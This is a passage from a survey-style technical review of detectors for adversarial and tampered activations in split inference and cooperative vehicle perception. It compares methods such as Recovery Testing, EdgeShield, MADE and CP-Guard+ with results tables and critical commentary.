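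A baseline monitor used only these two measures and raised an alarm when they fell outside a fixed radius. As mentioned earlier, its false-positive rate rose from 0.4% to 30.1% when the channel was noisy. The noise came in bursts that changed a small share of the values, sometimes by large amounts. In the noise settings that Yousefi and Debroy call moderate and severe, the bursts affected 30% of the samples, so the baseline may have flagged nearly every noisy clean sample.

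Squaring the differences lets a few large errors dominate the result, so Yousefi and Debroy add two measures that extreme values affect much less. They take the absolute difference between each received activation and its rebuilt value, then calculate the median of these differences and their median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the differences from their own median.

| Case | Differences from the rebuilt values | Reconstruction error | MAD |
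|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.1 |
| Clean with a noise burst | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 9.0 | 81.18 | 0.1 |
| Tampered | 0.3, 0.5, 0.9, 1.2, 1.8 | 5.83 | 0.4 |

By reconstruction error alone, the noise burst looks far more suspicious than the tampering. But the burst leaves the MAD unchanged, while the tampering raises it. The full monitor combines all four measures in a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around clean examples and flags anything outside it, so it needs no examples of attacks.

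The next table shows the AUROC under severe noise, with and without the noise-aware measures, for an attack that mixes in 80% of the target code.

| Network | Split after layer | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 12 | 0.794 | 1.000 |
| VGG19 | 16 | 0.750 | 1.000 |
| VGG19 | 18 | 0.662 | 0.994 |
| VGG19 | 20 | 0.314 | 0.555 |
| AlexNet | 3 | 0.534 | 0.953 |
| AlexNet | 6 | 0.606 | 0.768 |
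| AlexNet | 8 | 0.616 | 0.918 |
| AlexNet | 10 | 0.577 | 0.567 |
| MobileNet | 20 | 0.542 | 0.819 |
| MobileNet | 40 | 0.918 | 0.981 |
| MobileNet | 50 | 0.928 | 0.926 |

The new measures helped in nine of the eleven cases, often by a large margin. But at the deepest split points tested on VGG19 and AlexNet, the monitor was only slightly better than guessing. Yousefi and Debroy say this is because the attack produces more convincing activations in deeper layers. VGG19 misclassifies those with higher confidence, so the monitor is weakest where the attack is most dangerous. MobileNet's lowest score was instead at the earliest split point. Yousefi and Debroy suggest that noise disturbs the simple features of early layers more than those of deeper layers.

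Stronger noise made detection harder overall. For VGG19 split at layer 20, the AUROC across five attack strengths ranged from 0.815 to 0.857 under moderate noise, 0.555 to 0.853 under severe noise, and 0.465 to 0.689 under extreme noise. The extreme noise also lowered VGG19's own accuracy by 8.29 percentage points, so a link that noisy would need attention even without an attacker. Some results are irregular. For AlexNet split at layer 8, the AUROC rose from 0.808 under moderate noise to 0.918 under severe noise. More noise should not make tampering easier to detect, so a difference of 0.1 between two settings may not mean much.

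The near-perfect scores at VGG19's earlier layers may partly reflect a crude attack. At layer 12, passing genuine activations through the attacker's autoencoder, without mixing in any of the target, caused misclassification in 76.89% of cases. The monitor may be detecting poor reconstruction, and a more precise attack could be harder to catch. All the attacks in these tests used the same method, which replaces the whole set of activations with a decoded version. An attacker who changed only a few values by large amounts would produce something like a noise burst. The monitor might miss this, because the median and MAD barely respond to such changes and the monitor has learned from noisy but untampered data to tolerate some reconstruction error.

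### Telling attacks from hardware faults

An alarm from any of these monitors shows that activations are unusual but not why. Esposito and colleagues train a small classifier on labelled examples to distinguish clean feature maps from those affected by a hardware fault or a doctored input. The protected model is a ResNet-50 split between a device and a server, with an encoder that compresses the feature maps before transmission. The classifier has two hidden layers and runs on the server next to the Tail, the server's part of the model. They tested versions of the model that transmit between one and 12 maps.

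They generated the three classes from the same 2,500 photographs:

- For the clean class, they ran each image through the Head and saved the resulting maps.
- For the faulty class, they simulated 1,600 faults and applied each to three images, which gave 4,800 examples. Each fault flipped bits in whole groups of values, as a defective computing unit in a graphics processor might, and corrupted between 0.4% and 10% of a layer's outputs. They chose bits with a noticeable effect on the size or sign of a number.
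- For the attacked class, they used the input attack described earlier, which increases the overall size of the feature map until the predicted class changes. They attacked each image twice, with different numbers of steps up to a maximum of 300, for a total of 5,000 examples.

They then reduced each class to the same size and set aside 750 examples for the final test. With three transmitted maps, the classifier had an F1-score of 97.84% and required 31.07% more operations. The breakdown by class implies a slightly lower score, about 96.7%.

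| Transmitted maps | Clean cases flagged as attacks | Faults identified correctly | Attacks identified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.66% | 96.28% | 86.94% |
| 2 | 6.43% | 97.52% | 97.14% |
| 3 | 4.42% | 96.69% | 97.96% |
| 6 | 5.22% | 99.59% | 93.47% |
| 9 | 0.40% | 95.04% | 95.92% |

With one map, the classifier often confused clean and attacked cases, and transmitting more maps mostly reduced this. If one input in a hundred were attacked and there were no faults, only about 18% of the alarms would be correct with three maps, compared with about 71% with nine.

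The classifier may rely on how widely its input values vary and how large they get. With three maps, the values had a standard deviation of 0.70 for clean cases, 0.74 for attacked ones and 0.11 for faulty ones. The small increase for attacks makes sense because the attack is designed to enlarge the feature map. With nine maps, the largest value was 6.00 in the clean data and 20.17 in the attacked data.

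The low figure for faults is surprising, since flipping an important bit often makes a number much larger. The way Esposito and colleagues normalised the data might explain it. They used the mean and standard deviation of the values, and they write that they preprocessed the three datasets separately. A few enormous values in the faulty data would inflate its standard deviation, and dividing by it would push the other values towards zero. If they did normalise each class separately, faults would be easier to recognise in the test than in service, where the class isn't known in advance.

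Esposito and colleagues compared the classifier with two existing methods on the same data. With three maps, a fault detector based on simple statistics had an F1-score of 66.67%, and a version of Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis monitor had 84.58%. The comparison somewhat favours the new classifier, because it learned from examples of both threats while each of the other methods addresses only one.

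Because the classifier learns from labelled examples, it may also fail to recognise attacks unlike those examples. Every attack in training and testing came from the same procedure, so it was not tested on attacks that change the prediction without enlarging the feature map. When Kamoi and Kobayashi used examples of foreign images to set the weight of each layer in a Mahalanobis monitor, its AUROC on one image collection was 0.974, but this fell to 0.719 when the monitor had not seen that type of image during tuning. Versions of the same photograph may also have appeared in both the training and test data for the three-class classifier, which would make the test easier.

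If the classifier mistakes a fault for an attack, the server rejects one image but keeps accepting results from a defective chip. With three maps, the classifier made this mistake in 2.04% of faulty cases. If it mistakes an attack for a fault, the operator may take a healthy camera out of service, which could be what the attacker wanted. It made this mistake in only 0.03% of attacked cases. The operator can reduce both risks by having the device process a stored test image whose correct feature maps are known. A permanent fault that affects the calculation should show up again, while a doctored camera image should not affect the test.

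The classifier has no category for activations altered in transit, because Esposito and colleagues assume that the link is intact and that the attacker can change only the input. It would have to label such activations clean, faulty or attacked. If it chose "faulty", the operator would inspect the camera's hardware when the problem was on the link. Running the test image would help only if the attacker tampered with that transmission too. Even then, the operator would need to compare what the camera sent with what the server received to tell a bad chip from a compromised connection.

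## Following activations from layer to layer

A monitor that checks each layer separately can miss an attacked input, because the activations at each layer can be normal on their own. Suppose clean images give a value between 1 and 5 at one layer and about twice that value at the next, while an attacked image gives 2 and then 9. Each value is within its layer's normal range, but a 2 should be followed by about 4. In a real network, the early layers might still carry the features of a cat while the late layers carry those of a dog, two patterns that are each common among clean images but rarely occur together.

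### Reconstructing earlier layers from the last one

*A Few Large Shifts* describes a monitor based on the assumption that a doctored input changes activations sharply at only a few layers. Let x be the original image, x′ the doctored one, zₖ the activations of layer k, and Dₖ the number of those activations. The average squared change at layer k is

sₖ = ‖zₖ(x′) − zₖ(x)‖² / Dₖ

The assumption is that sₖ₊₁ is much larger than sₖ at a few layers and about the same as sₖ everywhere else.

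A monitor cannot calculate sₖ, because it never receives the original image. A procedure called Recovery Testing instead checks whether each layer fits the network's last hidden layer.

1. Before the system goes into service, the defender trains a small network for each monitored layer, which reconstructs that layer's activations from those of the last hidden layer. Training uses clean images without labels.
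2. For a new image, the monitor measures the squared error eₖ between the actual and reconstructed activations of each layer.
3. A softmax turns the errors into shares. The monitor then calculates the entropy H of the shares, which is highest when all the errors are equal.
4. With m monitored layers, the score is (log m − H) · log(average error).

The score is therefore high when the errors are large and concentrated in a few layers, as in this example with four layers:

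| Errors | Average error | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2, 2, 6, 2 | 3 | 1.24 |

"Recovery" refers only to this reconstruction. The test does not repair activations or restore the right answer. The reconstruction starts from the last hidden layer, which the attack has corrupted. If the network misclassifies a cat as a dog, the reconstructed activations will probably resemble a dog's.

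The size of the errors mattered more than their concentration. On CIFAR-10, Recovery Testing had an average AUROC of 0.964 over five attacks. Removing the concentration factor, (log m − H), lowered this to 0.954, while removing the error-size factor lowered it to 0.864. The results are therefore stronger evidence that attacks cause mismatches between layers than that the mismatches occur at only a few layers.

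### Testing the output and combining the scores

Some attacks barely disturb the hidden layers but still change the prediction. For these, *A Few Large Shifts* adds Logit-layer Testing. Logits are the class scores that the network converts into probabilities. The monitor applies up to six transformations to the image and runs the network again on each result. The defender tunes the transformations on clean images so that they change the hidden activations a lot but keep the prediction stable. A doctored image often lies close to the boundary between two classes, so its prediction should be less stable.

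For each transformation, the monitor calculates

log(H · Δℓ / Δz)

and then averages the results. Here, H is the entropy of the original prediction, which is high when the network is unsure, and Δz is the average squared change in the hidden activations. Δℓ is the squared distance between the new probabilities and a prediction that gives the original class 100%. Suppose there are two classes. If the original class has a probability of 95% after the transformation, Δℓ is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005. If it has only 60%, Δℓ is 0.32, or 64 times as large.

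Logit-layer Testing needs the image itself, so a server that receives only activations could not use it in this form. The server could still use Recovery Testing on its own layers.

The two scores have different scales, so the monitor calibrates them on clean data before combining them. It finds each score's percentile among clean images, converts the percentile to the matching value of a standard normal distribution, squares both values and adds them. A score at the median contributes 0, while a score higher than 99.9% of clean scores contributes 3.09², or about 9.5. If the two scores are independent for clean images, a threshold of 9.2 gives a false-positive rate of 1%, so a single score that extreme is enough to raise an alarm. Unusually low scores also count as suspicious, because squaring removes the sign.

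The table shows the AUROC for ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and DenseNet-121 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. FGSM changes the image in a single step, while PGD takes many small steps. CW searches for a small change that causes an error, and Square tries random square-shaped changes without using gradients. BEYOND is an earlier detector that uses a large separate network to compare the image with altered copies.

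| Dataset and attack | Recovery Testing | Logit-layer Testing | Combined | BEYOND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 0.999 | 0.975 | 0.999 | 0.989 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.969 | 0.986 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10, CW | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| CIFAR-10, Square | 0.854 | 0.975 | 0.960 | 0.993 |
| ImageNet, FGSM | 0.943 | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.976 |
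| ImageNet, PGD | 1.000 | 0.979 | 1.000 | 0.963 |
| ImageNet, CW | 0.922 | 0.941 | 0.912 | 0.955 |

Combining the tests protects against a failure of either one, but it doesn't always improve on the better test. For CW on ImageNet, the combined score was worse than either test's score alone. For PGD and Square on CIFAR-10, the reconstruction errors were spread across the layers much as they are for clean images, which *A Few Large Shifts* interprets as a sign that these attacks mainly affect the output. But on ImageNet, Recovery Testing detected PGD almost perfectly, so where an attack leaves traces can depend on the network and the images.

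The monitor adds 2.59 million parameters, compared with 20.62 million for BEYOND. *A Few Large Shifts* calls the monitor's overhead negligible, although it is 1.49 times the parameter count of ResNet-110, the small network being protected. A defender could probably shrink the monitor, since reducing the width of its reconstruction networks from 512 to 64 raised the average AUROC of Recovery Testing by 0.015.

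All these tests used doctored inputs. Recovery Testing might also expose a perturbation injected into the activations, because the layers before the injection would still match the true image and the later layers would not. It would not help a server that sees only the layers after the injection, since those would all be consistent with the false activations.

### Separating the classes at each layer

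*Pulling Back the Curtain* (Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) presents U-CAN, a detector that also trains without attack examples but uses the class labels of clean images. U-CAN attaches small auxiliary networks to 12 to 16 points in the protected model. Each auxiliary network reduces a layer's activations to a short vector and learns to place images of the same class close together, with a margin between classes. A doctored image that moves from "cat" towards "dog" should then be easier to detect as it crosses that margin.

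U-CAN passes the vectors to an existing detector, which makes the final decision. One such detector, Deep Neural Rejection (DNR), puts a classifier on each of several layers and rejects an image if their outputs are inconsistent. Mizrahi and colleagues tested three networks on three datasets, with three attacks at two strengths each. Averaged over all 54 combinations, U-CAN raised DNR's F1-score from 78.3% to 90.1%. The best competing method, a detector based on an autoencoder, scored 88.9%.

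Scores varied widely around this average from network to network. On vision transformers, DNR alone scored 66% to 69%, about the same as flagging every image when half are attacked, and adding U-CAN raised the scores to between 93% and 99%. On the two convolutional networks trained on ImageNet images, DNR alone scored at least 98%, and adding U-CAN lowered the scores to between 80% and 97%. The auxiliary networks seem to help when a layer's original activations separate the classes poorly, but they may discard useful information when those activations already separate the classes well.

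Mizrahi and colleagues also used the attacked images to choose the threshold with the highest F1-score for each combination. An operator who does not know the attack cannot do this, and a threshold set on clean data alone would probably give lower scores. The auxiliary networks increased the parameter count by about 1% for the vision transformer and VGG-16, and by about 25% for ResNet-50.

### Paths of important neurons

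An older way to compare layers needs less computation than either of these monitors. It records only which activations, or neurons, contributed most to the prediction. *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* (2019) reported an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.86 for this approach with AlexNet, an early image classifier, on ImageNet. Gan, Qiu and colleagues then developed faster versions, and hardware to run them, in *Ptolemy* (2020).

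The basic version of Ptolemy starts at the output for the predicted class and works backwards. Suppose that output is 10, the sum of contributions of 5, 3, 1 and 1 from four neurons in the layer before. If Ptolemy must account for at least 60% of the output, it marks the first two neurons as important. It then repeats the calculation for each of them, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. The marked neurons form the image's activation path, which Ptolemy stores as one bit per neuron.

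Before the system is deployed, the defender combines the paths of correctly classified training images in each class into a class path, which includes every neuron that was important for at least one of those images. For a new image, the monitor calculates what share of the image's important neurons are also on the path of the predicted class, and a small trained classifier determines whether the match is close enough.

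The method depends on classes having different paths. Among ten ImageNet classes, the paths in AlexNet averaged 36% similarity. Marking too many neurons makes the paths overlap more, while marking too few loses information. When the marked neurons accounted for 10% of each output, the AUROC was 0.86. It rose to 0.94 at 50% and fell to 0.91 at 90%.

Working backwards is slow because the monitor has to wait for the prediction and then sort many contributions. A faster version marks every neuron above a fixed threshold as soon as its layer finishes. On AlexNet, its AUROC was 0.03 lower than the 2019 method's, but it added only 2.1% to the running time on simulated special-purpose hardware.

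### A peak in the first layers

*EdgeShield* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2024) needs even less information. It is designed to detect adversarial patches, small printed or digital images that an attacker places in a scene to cause misclassification. A camera runs only the first two convolutional layers of VGG-16, discards suspicious images and sends the rest to a server.

A layer with C feature maps has C values at each position (h, w). EdgeShield averages them to get an attention map and uses the highest value in the map as its indicator:

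I = max over (h, w) of (1/C) Σᵢ Fᵢ(h, w)

The defender sets the threshold so that 95% of clean images fall below it. This requires no attack examples and no training beyond that of VGG-16. The monitor also doesn't depend on the model running on the server.

Zhong and colleagues tested five patches, each covering 6% of the image and designed to fool a different network. For four of them, the results were almost the same whichever of the first four layers of VGG-16 the team used. The fifth patch, designed for MobileNet-V2, gave the following results.

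| VGG-16 layer | Reported result | Implied detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.64% | 82% |
| 2 | 97.53% | about 100% |
| 3 | 89.01% | 83% |
| 4 | 55.47% | 16% |

They call their results detection rates, but their F-scores match only if the figures are detection accuracies, with half the images attacked and 5% of the clean ones flagged. The last column assumes this. On that assumption, the second layer catches nearly every patch, but a 5% false-positive rate is high for a device that discards the images it flags. If one image in a hundred contained a patch, only about 17% of the discarded images would have been attacked.

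### Which layer to monitor

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the indicator separates clean images from attacked ones most clearly in shallow layers. *A Few Large Shifts*, in contrast, cites earlier work in which attacked inputs left activations in the shallow layers largely unchanged but sharply altered those in deeper layers.

The two methods address different attacks. A patch is visible and concentrated in one place, so it can cause a strong local response from the first layer onwards. The attacks in *A Few Large Shifts* make changes too small for people to notice easily. They may not produce a peak in the early layers, but their effect can grow as later layers combine many small changes.

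Detection in later layers also depends on which statistic the monitor uses. Suppose a patch raises one position in an attention map to 9, while the surrounding positions are at 1. If the next layer averages each 3 × 3 neighbourhood, nine positions will be at about 1.9. The total increase is still 8, but the peak has fallen from 9 to about 1.9. EdgeShield measures the peak, so it loses the signal, while a monitor that added up all the changes would keep it. The path-based method from 2019 also detected patches, more accurately when they were larger, which suggests that patches leave traces well beyond the shallow layers.

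Direct evidence for either position is limited. EdgeShield's detection results differ clearly among the first four layers for only one patch, and for that patch the second layer works better than the first. In *A Few Large Shifts*, monitoring from layer 30 instead of layer 1 raised the average AUROC of the combined score by only 0.005. A large reconstruction error also doesn't show exactly where an attack took effect, because a change in the last layer can make an intact early layer fail to match its reconstruction.

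*Unity is strength* (2021) offers a better comparison because it applied three statistics, including the Mahalanobis distance, to the same ResNet. The most informative layer depended mainly on the attack, but also on the dataset and the statistic. It was the last layer for DeepFool, which looks for a small change that crosses a class boundary, and usually the second or fourth for other attacks. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that the best place to attach a small detector network to a ResNet also varied with the attack.

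The choice of layer may hardly matter if a detector uses gradients instead of activations. *AdvCheck* (2023) detected more than 95% of attacked images this way at every layer it tried, though only against FGSM.

The results also depend on the network. When Zhong and colleagues applied EdgeShield's indicator to the first layer of five networks, using the same statistic and the same MobileNet-V2 patch each time, their results ranged from 57% on Inception-V3 to 89% on VGG-16.

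Some of the apparent disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) retrained selected layers and found that a network's vulnerability lies in the early ones. *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020) found that the deepest layers were best for telling attacked images from clean ones. These findings can both be true if an attack exploits a weakness in the early layers and its effect grows in later ones. U-CAN also ignores the first few layers, but Mizrahi and colleagues chose the layers that best separated the classes of clean images and did not measure which layers best revealed attacks.

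The attacks and the statistics therefore probably explain most of the difference between EdgeShield and *A Few Large Shifts*, and the networks also contribute. Nobody has tested both methods on the same attacks and networks, which would be necessary to measure each effect. For a defender who expects patches, the second layer of VGG-16 is a reasonable choice and needs little computation. When the attack is unknown, it is safer to monitor several depths, though not necessarily every layer. Ptolemy matched the accuracy of monitoring all eight of AlexNet's layers by monitoring only the last three.

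*VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) also combines several depths. It protects CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by reading blocks 4, 8 and 12 of CLIP's image encoder. It averages the scores of three small trained networks and raises an alarm only if a separate classifier also flags the image. The detector caught 99.97% of successful PGD attacks, with 27 false alarms among 100,000 clean images. However, it was trained on PGD examples, so this result is weak evidence of how well it would detect a very different attack.

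### Moving a monitor to another network

A monitor that reads internal activations may stop working when the operator replaces the protected model, because the new model represents images differently. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tested this with a detector that summarises each of four stages of a network in 128 numbers, then calculates a score from the summaries and how similar they are to one another. On another network, without adaptation, the trained detector had an average AUROC of 0.299, which means it usually rated clean images as more suspicious than attacked ones.

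GraphRectify keeps the scoring part of the detector fixed and trains new modules to convert the new network's activations into the form the scoring part takes as input. To help with this, the old network processes the same image, and a small module uses its summaries to correct the new network's summaries, changing each number by at most 0.1.

The next table compares this method with training a detector from scratch on the new network. It gives the average AUROC over three image datasets, three pairs of networks and four attacks designed to fool both the classifier and the detector.

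| Share of training data used | GraphRectify | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.764 | 0.789 |
| 5% | 0.878 | 0.850 |
| 10% | 0.903 | 0.856 |
| 25% | 0.918 | 0.854 |
| 100% | 0.918 | 0.850 |

Reusing a detector worked worse than training a new one when there was very little data and better when there was more, the opposite of what one might hope. Limited training may have held back the new detectors. On CIFAR-10, they trained for five rounds of at most 2,560 images each, which covers less than a third of the 42,000 training images even when all of them were available. The scoring part that GraphRectify reuses had already been trained. It isn't clear how much of the advantage from reuse would remain if the new detectors trained for longer.

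GraphRectify also has to run both the old and the new network for every image, and adapting it requires PGD examples. With Recovery Testing, the defender would have to train new reconstruction networks, but clean images would be enough for that training, and the old model could be retired. EdgeShield would need no change because it uses its own copy of the first layers of VGG-16.

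## Comparing and rebuilding features from several participants

When several participants observe the same scene or person, the receiver can compare their activations with one another as well as with a record of clean data. If a lorry is in view of two cars, both feature maps should show it in the same place. If a phone's accelerometer indicates that its owner is running, the one in their watch should too. This redundancy lets the receiver check each participant against the others and sometimes estimate what a compromised participant should have sent.

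Comparing participants' embeddings also helps against an attacker who resends a genuine embedding from another occasion. Statistics of clean data cannot reveal this attack because the embedding is genuine, but it will probably conflict with what the other participants are sending now.

Cars that share feature maps usually run the same encoder, so the receiving car can compare the aligned maps directly. A microphone and a location sensor produce embeddings with no common scale, so the receiver must first learn how the embeddings are related.

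### Checking each car against the receiver's own view

Zhao, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *MADE*, assume that the receiving car is trustworthy and test each of its partners separately.

1. The receiving car detects objects twice, first from its own feature map alone and then after fusing that map with the partner's.
2. It matches the objects in the two results and calculates a match loss, which is high if objects it had found on its own have faded or moved.
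3. It subtracts the first feature map from the fused one and passes the difference through an autoencoder trained on differences between honest cars. The autoencoder's error is the reconstruction loss.
4. It compares both losses with those of honest cars and excludes the partner if they are unusually high.

For each object, the match loss is

max(p − p′, 0) + (1 − IoU)

where p and p′ are the detector's confidence before and after fusion. IoU (intersection over union) is the area that the two boxes around the object share, divided by the total area they cover. If the confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and the IoU is 0.5, the loss is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. If the confidence rises to 0.95 and the IoU is 0.9, the loss is only 0.1.

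The match loss covers objects that the receiving car had already found, so an honest partner can reveal hidden objects without raising it. For the same reason, an object that an attacker invents adds little or nothing to the match loss, and the monitor would have to rely on the reconstruction loss to detect it. The match loss is well suited to detecting the attack that Zhao and colleagues tested, which tries to hide real objects.

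To set the thresholds, the monitor converts each loss to a p-value, roughly the share of honest scores that are at least as high. If 27 of 2,800 recorded honest scores are at least as high as a loss, its p-value is (1 + 27) / (1 + 2,800), or about 1%. The monitor raises an alarm if either p-value is at most 2.5% or if both are at most 5%. This rule, called the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, is meant to give a false-positive rate of about 5%.

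The next table gives detection rates on V2X-Sim, a simulated driving dataset, with false-positive rates in brackets. Attack strength is the largest change the attacker may make to any value in the map.

| Monitor | Strength 0.05 | Strength 0.1 | Strength 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match loss only | 66.7% (15.0%) | 96.3% (13.8%) | 96.5% (12.4%) |
| Reconstruction loss only | 25.5% (2.5%) | 73.3% (1.8%) | 82.5% (1.5%) |
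| Both | 59.3% (7.6%) | 95.8% (6.9%) | 94.7% (5.5%) |

Combining the losses roughly halved false alarms compared with the match loss alone. It reduced detection only slightly, except against the weakest attack, which also did the least damage.

Zhao and colleagues measured the damage by average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that reflects both how many real objects the car finds and how many of its detections are correct. A detection is correct if its box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box. They also tested on DAIR-V2X, a set of recordings from real roads in which a car's only partner is a roadside unit.

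| Situation | V2X-Sim | DAIR-V2X |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no monitor | 61.82 | 64.97 |
| No attack, MADE running | 61.10 | 60.58 |
| Strongest attack, no monitor | 22.40 | 27.99 |
| Strongest attack, MADE running | 58.40 | 59.28 |
| Malicious partner always removed | 59.76 | 59.43 |

Under attack, MADE came within 1.4 points of perfect removal on V2X-Sim and within 0.2 points on DAIR-V2X. The DAIR-V2X test was easy to do well on because the roadside unit was malicious in every attack, so a monitor that always ignored it would have matched perfect removal, at 59.43. Without an attack, running MADE reduced the score by 4.39 of the 5.54 points that the roadside unit contributes, which suggests that MADE rejected the honest unit in most frames. The reconstruction loss was probably responsible, since it scored only 60.16 on its own without an attack, compared with 64.87 for the match loss.

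### Classifying the difference between two feature maps

MADE has to detect objects again for every partner. *CP-Guard+* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by working on the feature maps alone. The receiving car subtracts the partner's aligned map from its own, and a trained classifier labels the difference as honest or malicious. Subtraction removes most of what both cars see and leaves the places where their maps differ. When the classifier received the two maps side by side instead, its detection rate fell from 97.42% to 62.03%.

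Hu and colleagues trained the classifier on labelled examples from 9,000 frames of V2X-Sim, using five types of attack. An additional training objective groups honest examples around a common centre and pushes malicious ones away from it, so that unfamiliar attacks are more likely to fall outside the honest group. To test this, they left one type of attack out of training at a time and measured how often the classifier detected it. BIM is a version of PGD without the random starting point.

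| Attack | Strength 0.25 | Strength 0.1 | Strength 0.1, attack left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100% | 98.97% | 94.48% |
| BIM | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CW | 100% | 98.96% | 85.76% |
| FGSM | 94.24% | 56.80% | 28.57% |
| Random noise | 92.88% | 55.63% | 59.04% |
| Average | 97.42% | 82.07% | 73.57% |

The false-positive rate was at most 0.17% when the classifier trained on all five attacks, and at most 0.94% when one was left out. PGD and BIM are so similar that leaving out one of them is an easy test. The result for FGSM is a better guide to how the classifier might handle an unfamiliar weak attack. For strength 0.25, Hu and colleagues report an average of 92.94% on left-out attacks. But the individual figures they list are identical to those for known attacks and average 97.42%, so at least one of these results must be wrong.

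A low false-positive rate matters because the receiving car tests every partner in every frame. With three honest partners and independent errors, the car would exclude at least one of them in 16% of frames at a rate of 5.5%, but in 0.3% at a rate of 0.09%. The 0.09% rate may be somewhat optimistic, because frames from the same drive may have appeared in both the training and test data.

Hu and colleagues also compared average precision on V2X-Sim under PGD, CW and BIM attacks. ROBOSAC is an earlier defence that tries random groups of partners until it finds a group whose detections agree with the receiving car's own.

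| Defence | One malicious car, strength 0.25 | Two malicious cars, strength 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.15 | 1.27 |
| ROBOSAC | 62.21 | 59.70 |
| MADE | 65.33 | 63.15 |
| CP-Guard+ | 71.88 | 63.64 |
| No attack | 79.94 | 79.94 |

CP-Guard+ was clearly better than MADE against one malicious car and about equal against two stronger ones. With one malicious car, the gap widens to 69.92 for CP-Guard+ against 45.47 for MADE if a correct detection requires an IoU of 0.7 instead of 0.5. The wider gap is surprising, because the stricter requirement lowers the no-attack score by only 1.54 points, and excluding a car should not make the remaining boxes so much less precise. The two methods may not have been tested under the same conditions.

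On a server with graphics processors, CP-Guard+ ran at a median of 70.36 frames per second (about 14 milliseconds per frame), compared with 56.86 for MADE (18 milliseconds) and 20.76 for ROBOSAC (48 milliseconds). Hu and colleagues did not test an attacker who designs changes to evade the classifier.

### What a car loses by excluding a partner

MADE and CP-Guard+ discard the suspect's map and fuse the rest. Neither tries to restore what the excluded car actually saw. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, perfect removal of one malicious partner out of three left the receiving car 2.06 points below its score without an attack. Removing the second lowered the score by another 2.36 points, and removing the third lowered it by another 7.84. The first two removals had less effect because the remaining partners covered much of the same area.

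Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured a larger loss in *All Vehicles Can Lie*, where a simulated car scored 79.57 with its partners and 56.35 alone. Both results are averages over all objects, so the loss for a particular object can be worse. If only the excluded car can see a pedestrian behind a lorry, the pedestrian disappears from the fused map, and no other car can supply the missing features.

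A car that fails to exclude malicious partners can perform worse than one with no partners. When three malicious cars coordinated their changes, MADE scored 43.97, compared with 49.56 for the receiving car alone. MADE tests each partner separately, and each one's contribution can be too small to detect even if their combined effect is large. MADE also depends on its record of honest maps. Without this record, it scored 45.89 against a single malicious car, which is also lower than the receiving car's score alone.

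MADE and CP-Guard+ can work even if most partners are malicious, because they use the receiving car's own view as the reference. But an attacker may be able to corrupt that view too, for example by aiming a laser at the car's lidar, the laser scanner that measures distances. Yu and colleagues therefore use the previous frame as the reference. They divide the cars into two groups, detect objects from each group's maps, and compare the results with the previous detections:

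similarity = matched objects / (objects now + objects before − matched objects)

If each frame has 10 objects and 9 match, the similarity is 9/11, or 0.82. If only 4 match, it is 4/16, or 0.25. The similarity averaged about 0.8 for honest groups and rarely exceeded 0.3 for attacked ones. The receiving car regroups the other cars as its estimate of which ones are malicious changes. A malicious car makes every group it joins fail, so the receiving car can identify it by counting how many failed groups each car was in.

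With five cars, the method took two to four frames on average to identify every malicious car and needed 2.5 checks per frame, compared with 7.1 for ROBOSAC. In one of the four settings, it misclassified 6% of the honest cars. With 20 cars, it could take 500 frames. The method needs a correct first frame because an attacker who is active from the start would corrupt the reference.

Comparisons that cover a whole map can also miss small, local changes. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes an attack that made a real car appear to drift towards the victim's lane by at most half a metre per frame, which could cause the victim to brake for no reason. The attack changed less than 0.04% of the locations on the map. At a false-positive rate of 5%, MADE detected fewer than 10% of such attacks, hardly better than chance. A check confined to objects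 that affect driving decisions detected 58% to 84% in simulated traffic and about half on real recordings. A gradual drift might also pass a comparison with the previous frame, since each frame would closely resemble the one before.

### Separating corruption from clean embeddings

If participants hold different kinds of data, the fusion centre cannot simply leave one out, because its model expects an embedding from each. *CoPur*, a 2022 method by Jing Liu and colleagues, estimates what a compromised participant should have sent. Its participants are devices with a single owner, such as the sensors in a phone and a watch. The owner can protect them during training, but an attacker may compromise some later and send values of any size.

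The fusion centre joins the embeddings into one long vector h, with one block per device. Liu and colleagues rely on two properties of this vector:

- The attacker controls only a few devices, so the corruption is confined to a few blocks.
- Clean embeddings depend on one another, so they lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than h. An autoencoder learns this surface from clean data. It reproduces vectors on the surface and changes those that lie elsewhere.

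Suppose four devices each send one number, and every clean vector has the form (t, 2t, t, 2t), where t depends on what the person is doing. The surface is then a straight line. The correct vector is (3, 6, 3, 6), but device 4 is compromised and sends −24, so the fusion centre receives (3, 6, 3, −24).

One possible repair is to replace this vector with the nearest point on the line, the one that minimises the sum of squared differences. This gives (−3, −6, −3, −6), in which all four values are wrong. A larger false value would have moved the result further away.

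CoPur instead looks for a point on the surface that leaves as many blocks as possible unchanged. Finding it by trying all combinations would take too long, so CoPur minimises the sum of the distances, with one distance per device:

minimise Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − lᵢ‖, where l must lie on the surface

The table compares three candidates.

| Candidate | Device 1 | Device 2 | Device 3 | Device 4 | Sum of distances | Sum of squares |
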